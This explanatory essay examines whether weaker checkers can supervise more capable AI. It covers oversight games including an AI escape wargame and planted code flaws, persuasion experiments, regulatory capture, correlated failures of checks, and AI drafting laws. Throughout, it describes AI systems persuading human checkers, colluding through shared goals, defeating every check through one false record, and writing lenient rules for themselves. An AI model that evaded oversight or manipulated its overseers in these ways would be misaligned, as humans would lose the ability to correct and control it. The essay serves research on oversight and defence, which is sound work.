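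They expected skill at any one game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level, a model can't play at all, so a little more ability doesn't help. Above that level, skill rises steadily with ability. Eventually skill levels off because the game leaves no room for better play, as in noughts and crosses.

They tested this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose, because whatever the opponent adds, he can add enough to bring the two moves to five. The researchers asked models to write programs that played the game. The programs' ratings followed the three stages fairly well, and levelled off once models could find the winning strategy.

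A check is safest in a game where extra ability helps the checker a lot and the actor very little. The four games that Engels and colleagues used to imitate real supervision differed widely in how much extra ability helped each side.

| Game | The checker's job | Checker's gain from ability | Actor's gain from ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players work out which sixth player is secretly their enemy | Large | Smaller |
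| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after hearing both sides | Clear | None |
| Planted code flaws | A reviewer says whether a program hides a flaw | Almost none | Large |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI system escaping from a fictional company | Clear | Almost none |

The code game looks worst for the checker, but more capable models gained there because they more often managed to write a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no more likely to get past the reviewer. The game also favoured the reviewer to start with, so even the strongest authors got flaws past the weakest reviewers only about half the time.

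#### A chain of supervisors

If a weak system can't supervise a very strong one directly, it might supervise a slightly stronger one, which could then supervise the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues calculated when this works. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps helps only if each one is much more reliable than a single big jump would be.

Suppose the actor is 600 points abler than the checker, each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and the rules give the checker a 300-point advantage over an equally able actor. Supervising the actor directly succeeds 15 per cent of the time. If the gap is split into a chain of three 200-point steps, each step succeeds 64 per cent of the time and all three succeed 26 per cent of the time. The chain helps only because the rules favour the checker. Without that advantage, direct supervision succeeds 3 per cent of the time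 and the chain 1.4 per cent.

Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their games, and the best number of steps for each, to estimate how often supervision would succeed when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first supervisor. They estimated 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for planted code flaws and 9.4 per cent for wargames. Debate looks much better mainly because its judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing, whereas a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

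These rates are far below what society accepts for other dangerous technology. American regulators, for example, want a reactor's chance of serious core damage to stay below one in 10,000 a year. Engels and colleagues also point out that a developer would face the risk again with each new system. If supervision had a 10 per cent chance of failing with each generation of models, and a new generation arrived every six months, the chance that it had never failed would drop below half after three and a half years.

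The estimates are shaky, though. The researchers didn't run the chains, but calculated the results from lines fitted to single games. The models they tested spanned only 274 points of general ability, so a 400-point gap lies outside their data. They ran the tests between February and April 2025, and their highest-rated model was a version of ChatGPT-4o, which is now far behind the best. The ability ratings also come from people's votes on a website, which are a rough measure of intelligence.

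The games were simple too. The code flaws only had to pass automatic tests, and a person would often have spotted them. In the wargames, one model pretended to escape while another narrated the events. The narrator kept reusing stock characters, including a scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, who appeared in 12 per cent of the games. Success in such a story is weak evidence about whether a system could really escape. The researchers also told models to deceive, and a system with its own reasons to deceive might do it better.

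Later work hasn't settled even the most hopeful case. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports debate with weaker models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI models, though it found that debate helped people. This disagreement matters in a chain because every judge after the first human would be a weaker model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using methods like these in production.

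### The people inside the checks

Most judges, inspectors, keyholders and lawmakers are still human, and an actor may find it easier to persuade them than to defeat the procedure they run. The best evidence on how well AI systems persuade people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

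In the first three experiments, people rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, without being told whether the persuader was a person or an AI system, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

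| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win up to £1,000. For the last row, 43 of them returned to spend another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place. Yet none of the 275 people whose results the researchers estimated individually did better than the AI systems' average.

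In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a fundraiser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI system by about 21.

Participants also seemed unable to tell when a persuader was wrong. The number of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt lied to, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

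This is good evidence that AI systems now persuade strangers by text better than skilled people do. It's weaker evidence about inspectors or judges, who have files to consult, colleagues to ask and a professional duty to doubt. Changing someone's opinion on a policy by 13 points is also much easier than getting them to approve a dangerous project. The AI systems' lead was 5.4 points with people who already knew a lot about the topic and 7.0 with people who knew little, which suggests that expertise protects people only partly.

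Even a modest effect on each person can ruin a check that relies on several people. Suppose two of three keyholders must sign for a training run, as before, and a persuasive actor raises each keyholder's chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run from 10 to 40 per cent. The share of dangerous runs that go ahead then rises from 2.8 to 35 per cent.

#### Capture without cunning

Officials sometimes start serving the firms they regulate even when nobody has outwitted them. Economists call this regulatory capture, and George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they expect to shape it. In the US, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airline routes and fares. Between 1950 and 1974, 79 companies asked it to let them start scheduled services, and it approved none of them, which benefited the existing airlines much more than their passengers.

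A single case can't show how common capture is, and officials may be lenient for other reasons. American banking provides a better test, because federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many of the same banks on a schedule set by law. In 2014 the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks were more likely to fail later where state examiners were more lenient. The economists found no sign that examiners were trying to get jobs at the banks. State examiners seemed to worry more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

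Relying on the actor's knowledge can have the same effect. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX because they knew the aircraft best. The regulator's staff who approved the pilots' training didn't know that Boeing had made one automatic control system much more powerful. That system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

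Neither the state examiners nor the aviation regulator faced an opponent far smarter than they were. An AI system that knew more than its regulator, did much of the regulator's work and was pleasant to deal with would benefit from both kinds of weakness without deceiving anyone. Rost describes how this could happen lawfully. Legislators give an AI system one narrow job, see that it does the job better than any human office, and vote to give it another. Each vote is reasonable, and a crisis speeds up the process, because hardly anyone wants to punish a system for exceeding its mandate when it has just averted a disaster.

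### When the checks fail together

Using several checks is the usual way to make up for the weakness of any one of them, but it helps much less if a single event can defeat them all. If five independent checks each fail 10 per cent of the time, all five fail together only once in 100,000 times. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of an event that defeats all five, the chance of total failure rises about 5,000-fold, to roughly one in 20. A sixth check would make almost no difference, but cutting the chance of that event from 5 to 1 per cent would make total failure about five times less likely.

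Engineers call this a common-cause failure. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply and the emergency generators started as planned. The tsunami then flooded the site and left only one generator working. The plant had many generators, but most were low enough for the same wave to reach.

Rost argues that a large capability gap, like that wave, can disable every check at once. Legislators can still question and replace the leaders of a central bank that is secretive about its reasoning, so one weak check doesn't usually disable the others. But each check depends on legislators being able to tell whether the bank is doing well. If the institution were an AI system they could no longer evaluate, they would learn nothing from its disclosures, couldn't judge its answers, and wouldn't know when to replace it. Rost makes a similar point about the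 European Commission, which national experts, courts and voters all restrain in different ways. If none of them could understand its proposals, all three checks would fail at once.

Rost's argument is conceptual, not empirical, and it covers only three of the six tests he applies to any governing body. He thinks those three (legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination) depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the body. The other three fail for separate reasons, or might not fail. How far his argument extends to a particular set of checks therefore depends on how many of them need someone to evaluate the actor.

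Checks that look separate on paper often fail together. Suppose a developer's own AI system runs the safety tests and records the results. The safety team builds its case on that record, an auditor confirms that the case matches it, the keyholders sign because the auditor is satisfied, and an insurer bases its premium on the audit. One false record would get past all five checks. A fault in the software that stores the record would do the same by accident, but a capable actor might look for the one thing all the checks depend on. The chance that they all fail together is therefore likely to grow with the capability gap, even if nobody changes the checks.

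### Keeping the checks apart

#### Dividing power

In No. 51 of *The Federalist*, published in 1788 to win support for the new American constitution, James Madison argued that each branch of government needs both the means and a personal motive to resist the others. He wrote, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He also argued that officials should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay. Auditors of polluting factories in Gujarat lacked this kind of independence because the factories chose and paid them.

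Madison expected the legislature to dominate the other branches in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two houses, chosen in different ways and with as little in common as possible. Similarly, if no human institution can match an AI system, people could divide the work among several systems and give each a reason to expose the others. Rost thinks this might prevent a single failure from bringing everything down, though he doesn't develop the idea.

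The division fails if something unites the parts. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that Congress checks the president much less when the same party controls both branches, because members' loyalty to the party outweighs their loyalty to the institution. AI systems with a common goal would likewise check each other less. As with debaters, using systems from different developers would make a common goal less likely, but nobody can yet inspect two systems and confirm that their goals differ.

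#### Drawing lots

Ancient Athens chose its jurors by lot on the morning of a trial, partly so that nobody could bribe them beforehand. Random selection still works against an actor who has spent years winning people over. To control a permanent panel of five judges, the actor needs to win over only three. But if a lottery draws each panel from 1,000 qualified judges, and the actor has won over 50 of them, the chance that at least three of the five are on its side is about one in 900.

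Choosing judges by lottery protects against favours and old friendships, but not against an actor who can argue very well for something false during the hearing. If each judge has a 60 per cent chance of being fooled, a majority of a five-judge panel will be fooled 68 per cent of the time. With 51 judges, the figure rises to about 93 per cent, because the majority of a larger panel more reliably follows its members' tendency, right or wrong.

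#### Waiting

People's opinions drift back after a persuader stops talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

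A law can use this tendency by requiring a second decision after a delay. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. A law could similarly require a safety board to approve a dangerous project twice, six months apart.

The delay helps only if the actor can't keep talking in the meantime, and the follow-up didn't test what happens when it can. The delay also has to come before any irreversible step. People who had talked to the AI fundraiser were no more generous than others a few months later, but the charity still had the money from the first time. Delay does more harm when a decision is urgent, so an actor who wants to avoid it has a reason to make things seem urgent. A six-month wait also gives a system that works much faster than people time to do a great deal, including finding another way to get what it wants.

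#### Narrow channels

The checker can also limit how much the actor says. The AI systems in these experiments wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI systems write short messages at a human pace, the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The systems also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Among both people and AI systems, those who made more such claims changed more minds.

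This agrees with earlier studies that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews. In the largest, fact-filled replies persuaded people more than replies tailored to the individual, although another study found that tailoring worked well. The advantage came from volume, which is encouraging for a supervisor because a word limit is a bright-line rule that anyone can enforce.

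But the slowed-down systems were still as persuasive as some of the best human debaters after coaching, so the limit brought them down only to the top of the human range. A more capable system might also get more out of 50 words than these did. A tighter limit would be safer but would lose more of the advice that the checker wanted.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) takes the idea further. A person talks to a single AI adviser but may accept its claim only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. Like the guard at the laboratory, the person must reject a claim that fails, however good the adviser's excuse. If each limit were 20 per cent and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass five checks at most about once in 3,000 times. As with interactive proofs, it is much easier to establish such a limit for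 a sum than for a policy judgement.

#### AI assistants for the checker

A checker who can't keep up could get help from another AI system. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes one that reads a conversation between a person and an AI system that may be trying to manipulate her. After each exchange, it either sends her a private warning or stays silent. It can't see the other system's private reasoning or block its messages, so it helps only if it notices the manipulation and she believes the warning.

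*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains that careful supervision is too expensive to apply to everything a powerful AI system does. Developers therefore hand most of it to cheaper AI judges. These judges are typically weaker than the systems they supervise, so the capability gap reappears between two AI systems.

An assistant as strong as the actor has a different weakness, since it may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate, came from the same developer or shared a basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. It looked at models built on a different design too, and suggested that this alone may not make their mistakes diverse enough.

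Suppose an honest AI programmer makes ten mistakes that it doesn't notice. If the checker's AI assistant overlooks each of them independently 10 per cent of the time, it will miss one on average. If it shares half of the programmer's blind spots, it will miss five or six. In both cases the checker sees a short list of corrected faults and may feel equally reassured. Choosing an assistant from another developer should reduce the overlap, but the best models tend to be the most alike, so she may have to choose between a strong assistant and an independent one.

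AI assistants can also cause separate checks to fail together. If judges, auditors and regulators all relied on the same model, one flaw in it would affect every check, and anyone able to alter the model could influence them all.

### When the actor helps to write the law

All of these remedies are rules that somebody has to write and enforce. Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI systems, which are themselves subject to the law, will increasingly do both. In 2023 a city council in Brazil passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had drafted, and the councillor who proposed it revealed this only afterwards. The United Arab Emirates has said it plans to use AI to write laws nationally, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it for regulations. Some American federal judges have used it to research and draft opinions.

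An AI system that drafts or enforces rules for itself has a conflict of interest. Kolt's example is a system that writes lenient rules on cryptocurrency, or enforces strict ones half-heartedly, because it wants to trade online. He also gives a real case that involved no scheming. The "constitution" that Anthropic published to guide the behavior of its Claude models lists several Claude models as authors alongside five employees, and according to the document, the models often wrote the first draft. Anthropic invited them to help, much as banks helped to write the rules on their own capital.

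Kolt adds that drafting and judging may not be independent even if different offices do them. Only a few companies make the best models, so the AI system that writes a statute and the one that decides cases under it could well be built on the same model. Both would then inherit its values and mistakes. Legislators rely on courts to correct bad laws, but a flaw in the model that led to a bad law could also keep the court from correcting it.

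Speed and complexity could weaken the law as well. If AI systems produce rules faster than people can read them, or base them on reasoning people can't follow, citizens won't know what the law requires, and human officials won't be able to check whether anyone is obeying it. Kolt also worries about the opposite problem, in which AI systems detect and punish every small breach. People who wanted to challenge an unjust law might then be punished before they could make their case.

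Much of this is speculation, as Kolt acknowledges. People still vote on bills and sign judgments, even if they don't draft them. Companies have also always tried to influence the laws that bind them, and the law has still had some success in controlling them, though Kolt describes its record as mixed.

He suggests using AI systems to test whether other AI systems obey the law, though the testers could make the same mistakes as the systems they test. He also suggests requiring developers to put compliance with the law near the top of the documents that shape their models' behaviour. Anthropic's constitution has a short list of things Claude must never do, and breaking the law in general isn't on it. Adding it would be worthwhile now, while people write most laws, but it would restrain AI systems much less if they had drafted the laws they had to obey.

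A company's lobbyist usually has to persuade a legislator whose own staff can read the bill and object to it. If copies of one model drafted the bill, briefed the legislator and later enforced the law, probably nobody would notice what the model had overlooked or slipped in. A parliament could guard against this by using a different developer's model for each stage and keeping enough people who can still read a bill without AI help.
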